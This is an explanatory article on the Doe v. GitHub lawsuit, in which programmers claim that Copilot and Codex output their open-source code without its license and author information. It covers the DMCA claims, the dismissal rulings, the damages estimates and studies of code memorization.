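# Doe v. GitHub: the Programmers' Lawsuit over Copilot and Codex

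## What are Copilot, open-source licenses and the DMCA?

*Doe v. GitHub* is a proposed class action by programmers who published open-source code on the website GitHub. They are suing GitHub, its owner Microsoft and the AI company OpenAI over two AI programming tools, Copilot and Codex. The programmers allege that the tools can output their code without the author's name or license, and they argued that this violates the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 federal law. On September 16, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California and other western states, ruled against them on that claim. Two claims for breach of contract remain in the trial court.

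### GitHub, Codex and Copilot

GitHub stores each software project's files in a repository, which the owner can keep private or make public. The company began in 2008, and Microsoft bought it for $7.5 billion in October 2018. GitHub says it has more than 150 million developers and 518 million projects. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit's opinion in the case, Circuit Judge Eric Miller called GitHub the world's largest host of open-source software, meaning software whose authors choose to make the source code public.

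In May 2020 OpenAI collected Python code from 54 million of those public repositories. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company used it to build Codex. The researchers started with 179 gigabytes of files and removed those that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 gigabytes. None of the filters they list had to do with licenses. They then took models from OpenAI's GPT family, which had learned from ordinary text, and trained them further on the remaining code. The largest had 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Codex solved 28.8 percent of 164 hand-written programming problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3, a general-purpose model, solved none.

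Copilot ran on what Chen and colleagues call "a distinct production version" of Codex, about which outsiders know less. Miller, relying on the programmers' allegations, writes that it was trained on billions of lines of code, including code from "all available public GitHub repositories." The 159 gigabytes of Python were used to train the research model, so Copilot may have learned from much more.

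According to the programmers' first *Class Action Complaint* (2022), GitHub opened Copilot to a limited group on June 29, 2021, OpenAI released Codex on August 10, 2021, and GitHub began selling Copilot to individual developers for $10 a month on June 21, 2022. Copilot is an extension to a code editor. While the programmer types, the extension sends the code to Microsoft's cloud, where the model suggests a continuation.

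A language model produces such a continuation one token at a time. Tokens are words, parts of words or, in code, runs of spaces. Software first splits the text into tokens, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. In their tests, Chen and colleagues picked at random from the most probable tokens that together held 95 percent of the probability, so the same prompt could produce different code on different tries. They stopped when the output showed that a new function or statement was beginning.

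The probabilities come from training. At each position in the training files, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. When the model generates a completion, it doesn't look up any file or record where a pattern came from. But if a passage occurs many times in the training files, each token may become so probable after the tokens before it that the model reproduces the whole passage exactly or almost exactly. Researchers call this memorization.

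A second *Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed a week after the first for two more plaintiffs, gives an example. The lawyers typed `function isEven(n) {`, the opening of a JavaScript function that tests whether a number is even. Codex completed the function and then added test lines that the prompt had not called for, the last of which gave the expected result as `??`. The same lines appear in an exercise in Marijn Haverbeke's textbook *Eloquent JavaScript*, where the question marks are a blank for the student to fill in, and many students keep their answers in public repositories. The `??` is good evidence of memorization because it makes no sense outside the exercise. Copilot answered the same prompt with one line, `return n % 2 === 0;`. The lawyers traced that to a book too, but most experienced programmers would write the same line, so it is weak evidence of copying.

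Neither tool added an author's name, a copyright notice or a license to its answer. The lawyers alleged that this was a design choice, since nobody had trained Codex to track or reproduce this information.

In 2025 OpenAI gave the name Codex to a different product, an agent that carries out programming tasks by itself. The programmers had sued in 2022 over the 2021 model, which only continues text. Miller nonetheless describes Codex as a tool that "works autonomously to draft code based on a programmer's prompts," which fits the later agent better. This seems to matter little, because he treats Codex and Copilot as similar in every respect relevant to the case and writes only of Copilot after that. Copilot has also changed, and its users can now choose among models from several companies and use an agent mode added in 2025.

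### What the licenses require of a copier

Copyright covers source code from the moment the author writes it. Anyone can read the code in a public repository, but they have no general right to copy it into a product. An open-source license gives anyone permission to use, change and share the code, usually on conditions.

GitHub offers thirteen licenses to a user who creates a repository. Under two of them, the author gives up all rights. The plaintiffs' lawyers based their case on the other eleven. According to the second *Class Action Complaint*, these all require a copy to keep the author's name, the copyright notice and the text of the license. Together, these requirements form the attribution condition. The first two plaintiffs, J. Doe 1 and J. Doe 2, had both published code under the MIT License and version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL).

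The MIT License, named after the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, allows almost any use, including sale inside a closed commercial product. In return, the copyright notice and the permission notice "shall be included in all copies or substantial portions of the Software," according to the text in SPDX's standard catalogue of licenses (*MIT License*). The guide *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016) labels this clause "Attribution and Notice."

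Here is a short invented file under that license:

```
 1  // wordcount.js: counts the words in a text
 2  // Copyright (c) 2019 Ada Sample
 3  // Permission is hereby granted, free of charge, to any person
 4  // (... rest of the permission notice, then the warranty disclaimer ...)
 5  // To do: handle hyphens
 6
 7  function countWords(text) {
 8    const trimmed = text.trim();
 9    if (trimmed === "") return 0;
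10    return trimmed.split(/\s+/).length;
11  }
```

A programmer who copies the whole file into another project may rewrite lines 7 to 11 and delete lines 1 and 5, but must keep lines 2 to 4. (Some versions of the license add "including the next paragraph" to make clear that the warranty disclaimer must stay too.) It is less clear whether a programmer who copies only line 10 must also keep those lines. The condition applies to "substantial portions," which the license does not define, and one ordinary line is probably not substantial. Code completion tools often produce fragments of about that size.

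Many authors put the notice in a separate file named LICENSE at the top of the repository and leave it out of the code files. The duty is the same, but a person or program that reads only one code file won't find the notice.

The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (GPL, 2007) has a different purpose, which is to keep a program free for all its later users. It is a "copyleft" license, meaning that anyone who distributes a changed version must pass on the source code under the same license. Its rules on notices are also more detailed. Section 4 requires anyone who passes on exact copies of the source code to publish a suitable copyright notice on each copy, "keep intact" the notices stating that the license applies and that there is no warranty, and include a copy of the license. If Ada Sample had chosen the GPL, lines 3 and 4 would announce that license instead,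 and a company that built `countWords` into a program and distributed it would have to give its customers the program's source code as well as her name.

### Section 1202(b)

The lawsuit concerns Section 1202 of the DMCA, which protects copyright management information (CMI). CMI is information conveyed with a work that, according to govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, the government's edition of the copyright statute, includes the work's title, the names of its author and copyright owner, the contents of its copyright notice, and the "terms and conditions for use of the work." Programmers mostly encounter the DMCA through a different part, its takedown procedure, which lets a copyright owner ask a website to remove infringing material.

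In the invented file, line 2 is CMI because it contains a name and a copyright notice, and lines 3 and 4 are CMI because they contain terms of use. Line 1 is arguably CMI too, as a title, although the MIT License lets people who copy the file remove it. Line 5 is an ordinary comment. So the CMI is mostly, but not exactly, the same as the lines that the attribution condition protects.

Section 1202(a) deals with false CMI. Section 1202(b) deals with missing or altered CMI, and it has three numbered paragraphs:

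1. Paragraph (1) makes it unlawful to "intentionally remove or alter" CMI. The plaintiff must show that there was CMI, that the defendant took it away or changed it, and that the defendant did so on purpose. A person who deletes lines 2 to 4 of the file has done all this.
2. Paragraph (2) makes it unlawful to distribute CMI, or import it for distribution, while knowing that someone has removed or altered it without authority. What the defendant spreads here is the information itself, for instance a header in which another name has replaced Ada Sample's.
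3. Paragraph (3) makes it unlawful to distribute works or copies of works, import them for distribution or perform them publicly, while knowing that someone has removed or altered their CMI without authority. The distributor need not have done the removing. A person who receives lines 7 to 11 alone, knows that someone cut off the header and posts the code online falls under this paragraph.

All three paragraphs share two further elements. First, the defendant must have acted without the authority of the copyright owner or the law. The MIT License authorizes copying all or a substantial portion of the code only if its notice is included. Second, the defendant must have known, or in a civil suit had "reasonable grounds to know," that the act would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" a copyright infringement.

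A plaintiff therefore has to prove two states of mind, one about the CMI and one about infringement. For the CMI, paragraph (1) requires intent to remove it, and paragraphs (2) and (3) require knowledge that it was removed or altered without authority. A developer who strips the headers from files to make a download smaller meets the requirement about the CMI, but does not violate the section if they had no reason to expect that anyone would infringe as a result.

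None of the three paragraphs contains the word "identical". The main dispute in the case became whether a court should still require that the CMI be missing from an identical copy of the work. The programmers argued first in their opening brief on appeal, *Doe 1 Appellant Brief April 9 2025* (2025), that there is no such requirement.

A Section 1202 claim differs from a copyright infringement claim in what the plaintiff must prove. To prove infringement, the plaintiff must show that the defendant copied, adapted or distributed protected expression without permission. The defendant's knowledge does not matter to liability, and fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, is a defense. Section 1202 concerns the information attached to the work, and liability depends on what the defendant knew or had reason to know. The defendant need not have infringed any copyright, as long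 as the defendant had reason to know that the act would help or hide someone's infringement. The DMCA also has its own remedies, including statutory damages for each violation.

The difference matters because the programmers did not sue for copyright infringement. They complained about the missing names and licenses, and left aside whether a company may copy protected works to build a model, the main question in most lawsuits over AI training. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, regards this as an attempt to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability. Mullin writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting the defendants, and describes the claim as one about new code that was "similar" to the programmers' own. The programmers alleged closer copying, and Miller quotes their examples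 as "essentially verbatim."

### The case in court

A proposed class action is a lawsuit that a few named plaintiffs bring on behalf of a larger group, and it stays "proposed" until a judge certifies the group as a class. The named plaintiffs here are five programmers who use the pseudonyms J. Doe 1 to J. Doe 5. The second *Class Action Complaint* defines the group as everyone in the United States who owned a copyright interest in a work, offered it under one of the eleven licenses and stored it in a public GitHub repository during the period in question, and it estimates that the group has at least thousands of members. On the day of the first filing, Butterick (2022), one of the lawyers, spoke of possibly millions of GitHub users and believed the case was the first American class action over the training and output of AI systems.

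A defendant who files a motion to dismiss asks the judge to end a claim early, arguing that the plaintiff could not win on it even if every alleged fact were true. The judge therefore assumes the alleged facts are true when ruling, but need not accept the plaintiff's view of the law. All the rulings on the DMCA claim were on motions of this kind. No court has yet decided, after hearing evidence, whether Copilot reproduced a plaintiff's code.

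A judge can dismiss a claim with leave to amend, which lets the plaintiff revise and refile it, or with prejudice, which bars the plaintiff from pleading it again. Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* describes the first decision by the trial judge, Jon Tigar, as a mixed ruling that dismissed most of the claims apart from the core DMCA claim. After further dismissals and amendments, two contract claims remained in his court while the Section 1202(b) claim went up on an interlocutory appeal, which a higher court hears before the trial court has finished the case. Both courts had to consent to the appeal. Tigar did, as Law360's *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* reported, and the Ninth Circuit then agreed to hear it, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Accepts Appeal In GitHub DMCA AI Case* (2025). The dates of the briefs below come from ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe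 1 v. Github*, a case page on a site that follows AI copyright suits.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 3, 2022 | J. Doe 1 and J. Doe 2 file the first complaint in federal court in San Francisco |
| November 10, 2022 | J. Doe 3 and J. Doe 4 file a second, similar complaint |
| May 2023 | Tigar dismisses many of the claims, including those under Sections 1202(a) and 1202(b)(2) |
| January 2024 | Tigar rules on the amended complaint |
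| June 24, 2024 | Tigar issues the order dismissing the Section 1202(b) claim that later goes to the Ninth Circuit |
| September 27, 2024 | Tigar certifies that order for an interlocutory appeal |
| December 19, 2024 | The Ninth Circuit agrees to hear the appeal |
| April 9, 2025 | The programmers file their opening brief |
| July 11, 2025 | GitHub and Microsoft file their joint brief, and OpenAI files its own |
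| September 2, 2025 | The programmers file their reply brief |
| February 11, 2026 | Three judges hear oral argument in San Francisco |
| September 16, 2026 | The Ninth Circuit affirms the dismissal of the DMCA claim |

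## What did the programmers claim, and which claims failed first?

### The programmers, their lawyers and the defendants

Matthew Butterick, a Los Angeles lawyer, announced on October 17, 2022 that he was investigating Copilot with the Joseph Saveri Law Firm, a class-action firm in San Francisco. They filed the first lawsuit seventeen days later. Butterick (2022) wrote in *We've filed a lawsuit challenging GitHub Copilot* that they expected to add more parties and claims. The second action, for J. Doe 3 and J. Doe 4, followed a week after the first.

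The parties soon agreed to combine the two actions. Tigar notes in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2023) that the complaint of Does 3 and 4 became the operative one, which the defendants had to answer. The case kept the name and number of the first action, though. J. Doe 5 joined in June 2023 with the *First Amended Complaint*.

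The proposed class reaches back to January 1, 2015. Corbet (2022), in *Class action against GitHub Copilot*, an article for the Linux news site LWN, noted that the class definition seems to leave out authors who never used GitHub but whose code other people uploaded there, as often happens.

The programmers asked to stay anonymous because people had threatened their lawyers. They showed Tigar three emails wishing death on one of the lawyers because of the case, and said there had been many more. GitHub and Microsoft replied that nasty messages were "a fact of modern life in the era of internet 'trolls.'" Tigar disagreed, writing that these were private messages sent to one man, not public mockery, and that it was reasonable to fear that one of the many senders might act. The defendants already knew the programmers' real names under a protective order, so the pseudonyms did not hamper their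 defense. Tigar allowed the pseudonyms "at this time," but noted that class members may later have a right to know who represents them.

GitHub is a defendant because it sells Copilot, and OpenAI because it trained Codex. The lawyers named Microsoft as GitHub's owner and Copilot's host, and alleged that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. The first *Class Action Complaint* named six OpenAI entities. It alleged that the nonprofit OpenAI, Inc. controlled the other five, and that OpenAI, L.P., a for-profit partnership, had co-created Copilot and received OpenAI's revenue from it. The remaining four were the partnership's general partner and three entities connected with the OpenAI Startup Fund. By January 2024 there were fifteen OpenAI entities, all named in the Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Second Amended Complaint* (2024).

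All the defendants objected that the programmers had not explained which defendant did what. Tigar found that the programmers had explained enough to give each company fair notice of the case against it. He expressly left open whether owning or controlling another company was enough to make a defendant liable.

### Twelve counts

News reports differ on the number of claims, partly because some counts contain several. Corbet lists eleven, leaving out the request for a declaration. The operative complaint has twelve counts:

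1. Violation of the DMCA, by falsifying, removing or altering CMI and by distributing code without it.
2. Breach of the open-source licenses, by giving out code without meeting the attribution condition.
3. Interference in a contractual relationship, by hiding the license terms from the people who receive the code.
4. Fraud, because GitHub had allegedly promised its users not to sell or distribute their licensed code outside GitHub.
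5. False designation of origin, by presenting the programmers' code as the defendants' or Copilot's own.
6. Unjust enrichment, by profiting from the code.
7. Unfair competition, based largely on the other alleged violations.
8. Breach of GitHub's privacy policy and terms of service.
9. Violation of the California Consumer Privacy Act, by sharing and selling users' personal data.
10. Negligence, by failing to stop what the lawyers called a continuing data breach.
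11. Civil conspiracy, by working together on Copilot.
12. Declaratory relief, a request that the court formally declare the parties' rights.

In their motion to dismiss, excerpted in HackerNoon's *Privacy Claims Against GitHub Fail* (2023), GitHub and Microsoft pointed out that the programmers were complaining about lost privacy in counts 8 to 10, though the lawsuit was about the failure to name them publicly. The two complaints can be compatible, since a programmer can want credit for a function and still not want a password or home address to leak. But the programmers never specified what private information Copilot had exposed, and Tigar later dismissed the three counts for that reason.

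### Why there was no infringement claim

The programmers did not claim copyright infringement. Corbet found their choice of contract law unusual, because breaking an open-source license is normally treated as a copyright violation. Law360's *DOE 1 et al v. GitHub, Inc. et al* (2022) also lists the nature of the suit as "Contract: Other."

The programmers' lawyers discussed fair use in the first complaint, in a passage that appears in HackerNoon's *Copilot Was Launched Despite a Tendency to Produce Unlawful Outputs*. GitHub's former chief executive, Nat Friedman, had written in June 2021 that training on public data is fair use, and GitHub's support staff had told a customer that the machine learning community considered it fair use. The lawyers called Friedman's statement "pure speculation" because no court had ruled on the question. They then argued that the question did not matter, because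 fair use is a defense to copyright infringement, not to "any other claim alleged herein."

The programmers stated openly that their choice of claims kept fair use out of the case. They did not say in that passage that this was why they chose those claims, though it is a natural inference. If that was their plan, it has worked so far, at least in that neither of Tigar's first two orders discusses fair use. Corbet had expected fair use to be one of the turning points.

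Registration may have been another reason, though this is also an inference. Under Section 411(a) of the copyright statute, the owner of an American work generally has to register it with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement. An owner who registers late usually cannot get statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of actual loss. Many open-source authors never register their code, which may change every week. Courts have generally not required registration for a claim under Section 1202, and a contract claim doesn't need it. The proposed class fits this explanation, since its members had to own a copyright but didn't need to have registered it.

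An infringement claim would also have quickly raised the question of whether each snippet was creative enough for copyright protection. Corbet doubted that the textbook's `isEven` function was, and called it slow and buggy. Leaving out an infringement claim did not fully avoid that question, because a Section 1202(b) claim still requires a link to someone's infringement.

But the choice caused several state-law counts to fail in January 2024. They were complaints about copying, and federal law reserves most such complaints for copyright claims.

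### The $9 billion estimate

The complaint attracted attention for its damages. Under Section 1203 of the DMCA, a court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation of Section 1202. Corbet quotes the lawyers' estimate that the total "will exceed $9,000,000,000," and they reached it in three steps:

- Microsoft had reported 1.2 million Copilot users in June 2022. The lawyers assumed that each had received one unlawful output, in up to fifteen months of use.
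- They counted three violations for each output, because the author's name, the copyright notice and the license terms were all missing. This makes 3.6 million violations.
- They multiplied these by the minimum award of $2,500, which gives exactly $9 billion.

The arithmetic is correct, and the minimum award matches the statute. Counting three violations per output is harder to justify. Section 1203 sets the award "for each violation," but does not specify whether one output that lacks three pieces of CMI is one violation or three. If it counts as one, the same assumptions give $3 billion.

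The assumption about users matters even more. Elsewhere in the complaint, the lawyers made a much lower estimate by assuming that only 1 percent of users had ever received an unlawful output, and only once each. The table compares the two estimates and adds a version with a single violation per output. The lawyers calculated neither that version nor the $90 billion maximum.

| Assumption | Violations | At $2,500 each | At $25,000 each |
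|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of users, three violations each | 36,000 | $90 million | $900 million |
| Every user, one violation each | 1,200,000 | $3 billion | $30 billion |
| Every user, three violations each | 3,600,000 | $9 billion | $90 billion |

Techrights (2023), a website critical of Microsoft, first mistakenly attributes the $9 billion to the 36,000 violations in the low estimate, which would give only $90 million, and then quotes the right calculation. The lawyers' low estimate applies 1 percent to users, whereas GitHub had said that about 1 percent of Copilot's suggestions might contain a longer match with the training code. A regular user sees many suggestions, so the low estimate is probably cautious on this point. But a match with a file on GitHub is a violation only if the file belongs to a class member and carries CMI, and if the defendants had the state of mind that Section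 1202(b) requires.

The lawyers' demand for judgment, reprinted in HackerNoon's *Plaintiffs Seek Redress and Judgments in GitHub Copilot Lawsuit* (2023), begins with a permanent injunction that would make GitHub add the missing information to Copilot's output. The lawyers also asked for attorney's fees and, on several counts, punitive damages.

Some people in the open-source community disliked the sums involved. Corbet cites the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that helps enforce open-source licenses, for the principle that enforcement should aim for compliance, not financial gain. He worried that a huge payout would attract more lawyers and scare companies away from free software. He also worried that if the companies paid to settle, nobody would learn whether Copilot had broken the licenses.

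The programmers seem to have given up on the $9 billion, or at least to have stopped putting it first, before they lost the DMCA claim. In May 2023 Tigar ruled that they could seek an injunction but not yet damages, because they had not shown Copilot reproducing their own code. The following January he let three of them seek damages again. Yet the *Second Amended Complaint*, filed that month, has the words "For Injunctive Relief" under the title of its DMCA count, and the count ends by requesting an injunction and no sum of money.

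### The order of May 2023

GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI moved to dismiss the whole complaint on January 26, 2023, according to *J. DOE 3, et al., v. GitHub, Inc. et al*, The Fashion Law's list of filings in the second action. Tigar ruled on May 11.

Tigar dismissed five of the claims with leave to amend: false CMI under Section 1202(a), interference with contracts, fraud, false designation of origin and violation of the California Consumer Privacy Act. The defendants had argued against all five. In reply, the programmers' lawyers wrote only that they "do not concede" that these claims were inadequate, and asked for permission to rewrite them. Because only one side had presented arguments, Tigar declined to rule on whether the claims were sound.

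The privacy claims failed because the programmers had not identified any sensitive information. Without this, Tigar could not tell whether their privacy had been injured. The same reasoning applied to the claims for breach of GitHub's policies, negligence, and violation of the Consumer Privacy Act. He again allowed them to amend these claims.

California's Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff sue over a business practice because it violates some other law, so such a claim usually fails if the plaintiff can't establish that violation. Tigar dismissed the parts of the programmers' unfair competition claim that rested on claims he had already dismissed. Another part rested on the DMCA claims that survived, but it also required the programmers to show that they had lost money or property. Their lawyers argued in a brief that the programmers' code had lost value and that they were less likely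 to be hired. Tigar could not find any such injury in the complaint, so he dismissed this part too. The lawyers had not defended the remaining parts, which rested on California common law and the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, and he dismissed those as well. He gave the programmers leave to amend the whole unfair competition claim.

The judge dismissed only two counts with prejudice, civil conspiracy and declaratory relief. Under the law he applied, neither is an independent ground for a lawsuit. Conspiracy is a way to hold someone responsible for another person's wrong, and a court can grant a declaration to a plaintiff who wins on another claim. The programmers lost little, because they could still ask for a declaration, and their lawyers moved the conspiracy allegation into the DMCA count in the *Second Amended Complaint*.

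The claim for breach of the open-source licenses survived. The defendants had argued that the programmers did not specify which licenses or provisions were involved. Tigar disagreed, because the programmers had attached all eleven licenses to their complaint and named three duties that each imposes. They did not have to cite the exact subsections. The defendants also argued that GitHub's terms of service permitted training on the code. Tigar called this irrelevant because the license claim, as written, concerned only Copilot's output.

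The claims under Section 1202(b)(1) and (b)(3) survived too. The judge dismissed the (b)(2) claim with leave to amend, because the programmers had not described a specific instance of Copilot distributing altered CMI.

The missing allegations about training also weakened the unjust enrichment claim. The defendants argued that federal copyright law preempted, or displaced, this state-law claim because it sought to protect a right that copyright already covers. The programmers' lawyers answered that they were also objecting to the use of the code for training, which is different from copying it. Tigar agreed that federal law does not preempt a state tort claim about unauthorized use. But the unjust enrichment count described only reproducing code as output and preparing derivative works, which are new works based on an existing one. Because copyright covers both activities, he dismissed the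 claim with leave to amend.

His reasoning gave the lawyers an obvious way to revise the claim, and on June 8, the last of the 28 days he had allowed, they filed the *First Amended Complaint*, which had eight claims. The lawyers dropped fraud, false designation of origin and the Consumer Privacy Act, and based the unjust enrichment claim on training. They replaced the old interference claim with two, for intentional and negligent interference with prospective economic relations. The negligence claim was now about the allegedly careless design of systems trained on licensed code. The claim about GitHub's policies became a narrower contract claim, against GitHub alone, for selling the licensed code. The defendants moved to dismiss every claim except the two for breach of contract.

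### The preemption ruling of January 2024

Tigar dealt with the rewritten claims in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Under Section 301 of the Copyright Act, a plaintiff cannot use state law to enforce a right equivalent to copyright. Courts in the Ninth Circuit apply a test with two parts:

1. *Subject matter.* Is the state claim about the kind of work that copyright covers? Computer code counts as a literary work, and the programmers did not seriously dispute this part.
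2. *Equivalent rights.* Is the plaintiff trying to protect one of the exclusive rights in Section 106 of the Act? These are the rights to reproduce a work, prepare derivative works from it, distribute it, perform it and display it.

A claim can survive the second part if it contains an "extra element" that makes it "qualitatively different" from a copyright claim. Suppose Ada Sample, the invented author of the word-counting program, sues a company under state law for earning money from unauthorized copies of the program. Her complaint is about copying and distribution, so copyright law displaces it. But suppose instead that she showed the company an unpublished program after it promised to keep the code secret, and it broke that promise. Her claim would then depend on a breach of trust, which a plaintiff does not have to prove in a copyright case.

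A claim can still be preempted even if it requires proof of more than copyright infringement does. Intentional interference, for example, requires that the defendant knew about the plaintiff's relationship with a third party and disrupted it on purpose, neither of which is necessary for copyright infringement. But these extra requirements may leave the basic complaint unchanged, and Tigar found that this was true of the programmers' claims.

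The programmers based their interference claim on the theory that anyone who uses open-source software forms a contract with its author on the terms of the license. They argued that when Copilot emits the code without the license, the user never learns of the terms and the relationship never begins. Tigar agreed with the defendants that this claim amounted to a right to control the reproduction and distribution of code to the public, which copyright already provides. He noted that the programmers had not argued for an extra element that would distinguish their claim from a copyright claim. He added that other courts had already rejected lost business as such an element, because copyright protects the right to distribute a work.

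**Unjust enrichment.** The programmers now alleged that the defendants had used their code for training without following the licenses. They relied on *Altera Corp. v. Clear Logic*, the 2005 Ninth Circuit decision that was the source of the rule about unauthorized use Tigar had cited in May.

Altera made programmable computer chips and licensed software to its customers on the condition that they use it only to program Altera's chips. Running the software produced a file called a bitstream. Clear Logic, a competitor, took bitstreams from Altera's customers and used them to make a different type of chip. Altera sued under state law, alleging that Clear Logic had induced the customers to break their licenses. The Ninth Circuit let these claims go ahead because Altera was objecting to the use of the bitstream, the software's end-product, and none of the exclusive rights in the Copyright Act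 covers that use.

Tigar decided that the programmers had read *Altera* too selectively. They were mainly complaining that the defendants had reproduced the code itself to prepare derivative works, and Tigar quoted their allegation that the defendants had no license "to create Derivative Works based upon the Licensed Materials." They were not objecting to the use of their software's end-product, which in Ada Sample's case would be the word count that her function returns.

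The distinction from *Altera* is convincing up to a point. The programmers could still reasonably argue that training is a use in the ordinary sense, and Section 106 does not list "use" among the exclusive rights. Tigar had also stated the rule more broadly in May 2023 than he applied it in 2024. On the other hand, it is hard to train a model on code without first copying it, and the lawyers' mention of derivative works made the claim look even more like a copyright claim. Whether a trained model is a derivative work of its training data is disputed, but Tigar did not need to decide that because he was working from the programmers' own description.

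In their negligence claim, the programmers alleged that the defendants owed them a duty of care and breached it by designing and running systems trained on their code without authorization. The defendants replied that this was just a duty not to infringe copyright. Tigar agreed that the claim was an infringement claim under a different name.

He dismissed all of these claims with prejudice because he did not believe the programmers could repair them. In the same order, he dismissed the remaining DMCA claims with leave to amend, because the programmers' own examples showed modified rather than identical copies of their code.

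Tigar dismissed the unfair competition claim with prejudice only to the extent that it depended on the claims for interference, unjust enrichment and negligence, a limit he repeated in a footnote at the end of the order. The remainder could presumably still be based on the alleged DMCA violations, if the programmers revived those claims.

The *Second Amended Complaint*, which the programmers' lawyers filed on January 25, 2024, has only three counts: violation of the DMCA, breach of the open-source licenses, and breach of GitHub's policies by selling licensed code. The programmers thus dropped the rest of the unfair competition claim before the court ruled on it. Their lawyers may have overlooked some of the old text, because the list of questions common to the class still includes whether the defendants interfered with the programmers' economic prospects, although no count depends on the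 answer.

### What happened to each claim

The numbers follow the operative complaint of November 2022, which has twelve counts. Count 1 has three rows because its parts had different outcomes.

| Claim | Legal basis | Order of May 2023 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. False CMI | DMCA, Section 1202(a) | Dismissal with leave to amend | The programmers dropped it |
| 1. Distribution of altered CMI | DMCA, Section 1202(b)(2) | Dismissal with leave to amend | The programmers dropped it |
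| 1. Removal of CMI and distribution of code without it | DMCA, Section 1202(b)(1) and (3) | Survived | Dismissal in January 2024 and again in June 2024; the Ninth Circuit affirmed in September 2026 |
| 2. Breach of the open-source licenses | California contract law | Survived | Pending |
| 3. Interference with contracts | California tort law | Dismissal with leave to amend | The programmers replaced it with two new interference claims; dismissal of both with prejudice in January 2024 |
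| 4. Fraud | California common law | Dismissal with leave to amend | The programmers dropped it |
| 5. False designation of origin | Lanham Act | Dismissal with leave to amend | The programmers dropped it |
| 6. Unjust enrichment | California Business and Professions Code, Section 17200, and common law | Dismissal with leave to amend | Dismissal with prejudice in January 2024 |
| 7. Unfair competition | Lanham Act; Section 17200; common law | Dismissal with leave to amend | Partial dismissal with prejudice in January 2024; the programmers dropped the rest |
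| 8. Breach of GitHub's policies | California contract law | Dismissal with leave to amend | The programmers narrowed it to the sale of licensed code by GitHub; pending |
| 9. Misuse of personal data | California Consumer Privacy Act | Dismissal with leave to amend | The programmers dropped it |
| 10. Negligence | California tort law | Dismissal with leave to amend | The programmers based it on training instead; dismissal with prejudice in January 2024 |
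| 11. Civil conspiracy | California common law | Dismissal with prejudice | The allegation moved into the DMCA count |
| 12. Declaratory relief | Federal and California declaratory judgment statutes | Dismissal with prejudice | Still possible as a remedy on another claim |

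## How often do Copilot and similar tools reproduce existing code?

Copilot rarely reproduces long passages of existing code. GitHub itself has reported that between about 0.01 percent and 1 percent of suggestions do so, depending on what counts as a match. GitHub examined some of the copying closely and found that most of it involved code that appears in more than a hundred files. This was a problem for the programmers, who needed to show that Copilot reproduced their own code and did not allege that their code was common.

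### Why a model memorizes some code

In the *Second Amended Complaint*, the programmers' lawyers cited *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). Carlini, Lee and colleagues took passages from a model's training data and gave the model everything except the last 50 tokens, about 25 words of English. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, always choosing the most probable next token, produced those 50 tokens exactly. They mainly tested GPT-Neo, a family of four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Its training data was the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of books, web pages and source code.

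They found that three factors matter:

- **Repetition.** The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training data. The share they reproduced rose steadily with each multiplication of the number of copies, up to about 900.
- **Model size.** A model with ten times as many parameters reproduced 19 percentage points more of the test passages.
- **Length of the prompt.** The largest model reproduced 33 percent of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens, and 65 percent after 450.

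These percentages are high because the researchers deliberately filled the sample with repeated passages. They estimated that a model with 6 billion parameters had memorized at least 1 percent of its whole training set, the Pile. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives a range of 0.1 to 10 percent from earlier studies of various models. None of these figures is comparable with GitHub's 1 percent, because they measure how much of the training data a model can reproduce, while GitHub measured how many of Copilot's suggestions match existing code.

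Some exact matches are not caused by memorization. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data, and it still completed about 6 percent of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which capable models reproduced passages from outside their training data about as often as similar passages from inside it, because they were copying text already in the prompt. Researchers therefore have to compare a model's results with its results on similar text it was not trained on to prove memorization.

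The programmers' lawyers used a study by Carlini and colleagues to argue that Copilot would reproduce more code verbatim as its models grew. The study supports this only if nothing else changes. Developers can remove duplicates from the training data, which reduces memorization but does not eliminate it. Carlini and colleagues also did not test Copilot. They were citing a result from GitHub when they wrote that Copilot reportedly "rarely emits memorized code in benign situations." Judge Tigar later quoted this as the study's own conclusion when he found the study unpersuasive.

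Models memorize license texts especially often because many repositories contain them. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) reports this for coding models, which also memorized documentation, data structures and even some unique snippets. A model that has memorized the MIT License may still produce a licensed function without including the license.

### GitHub's figures

The result that Carlini and colleagues cited comes from *GitHub Copilot research recitation* (GitHub, 2021). In an internal trial, nearly 300 GitHub employees used an early version of Copilot in their daily work. One of the company's engineers collected 453,780 Python suggestions and searched them for overlaps of at least 60 "words" with the training data. Each name, number and punctuation mark counted as a word, so 60 words make about six average lines of code. Code that the user had already typed also counted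 toward the 60 words.

| What the engineer counted | Suggestions | Share of all suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of at least 60 words | 473 | 0.1% |
| The same, without near-repeats of other cases | 185 | 0.04% |
| "Recitations" | 41 | 0.009% |

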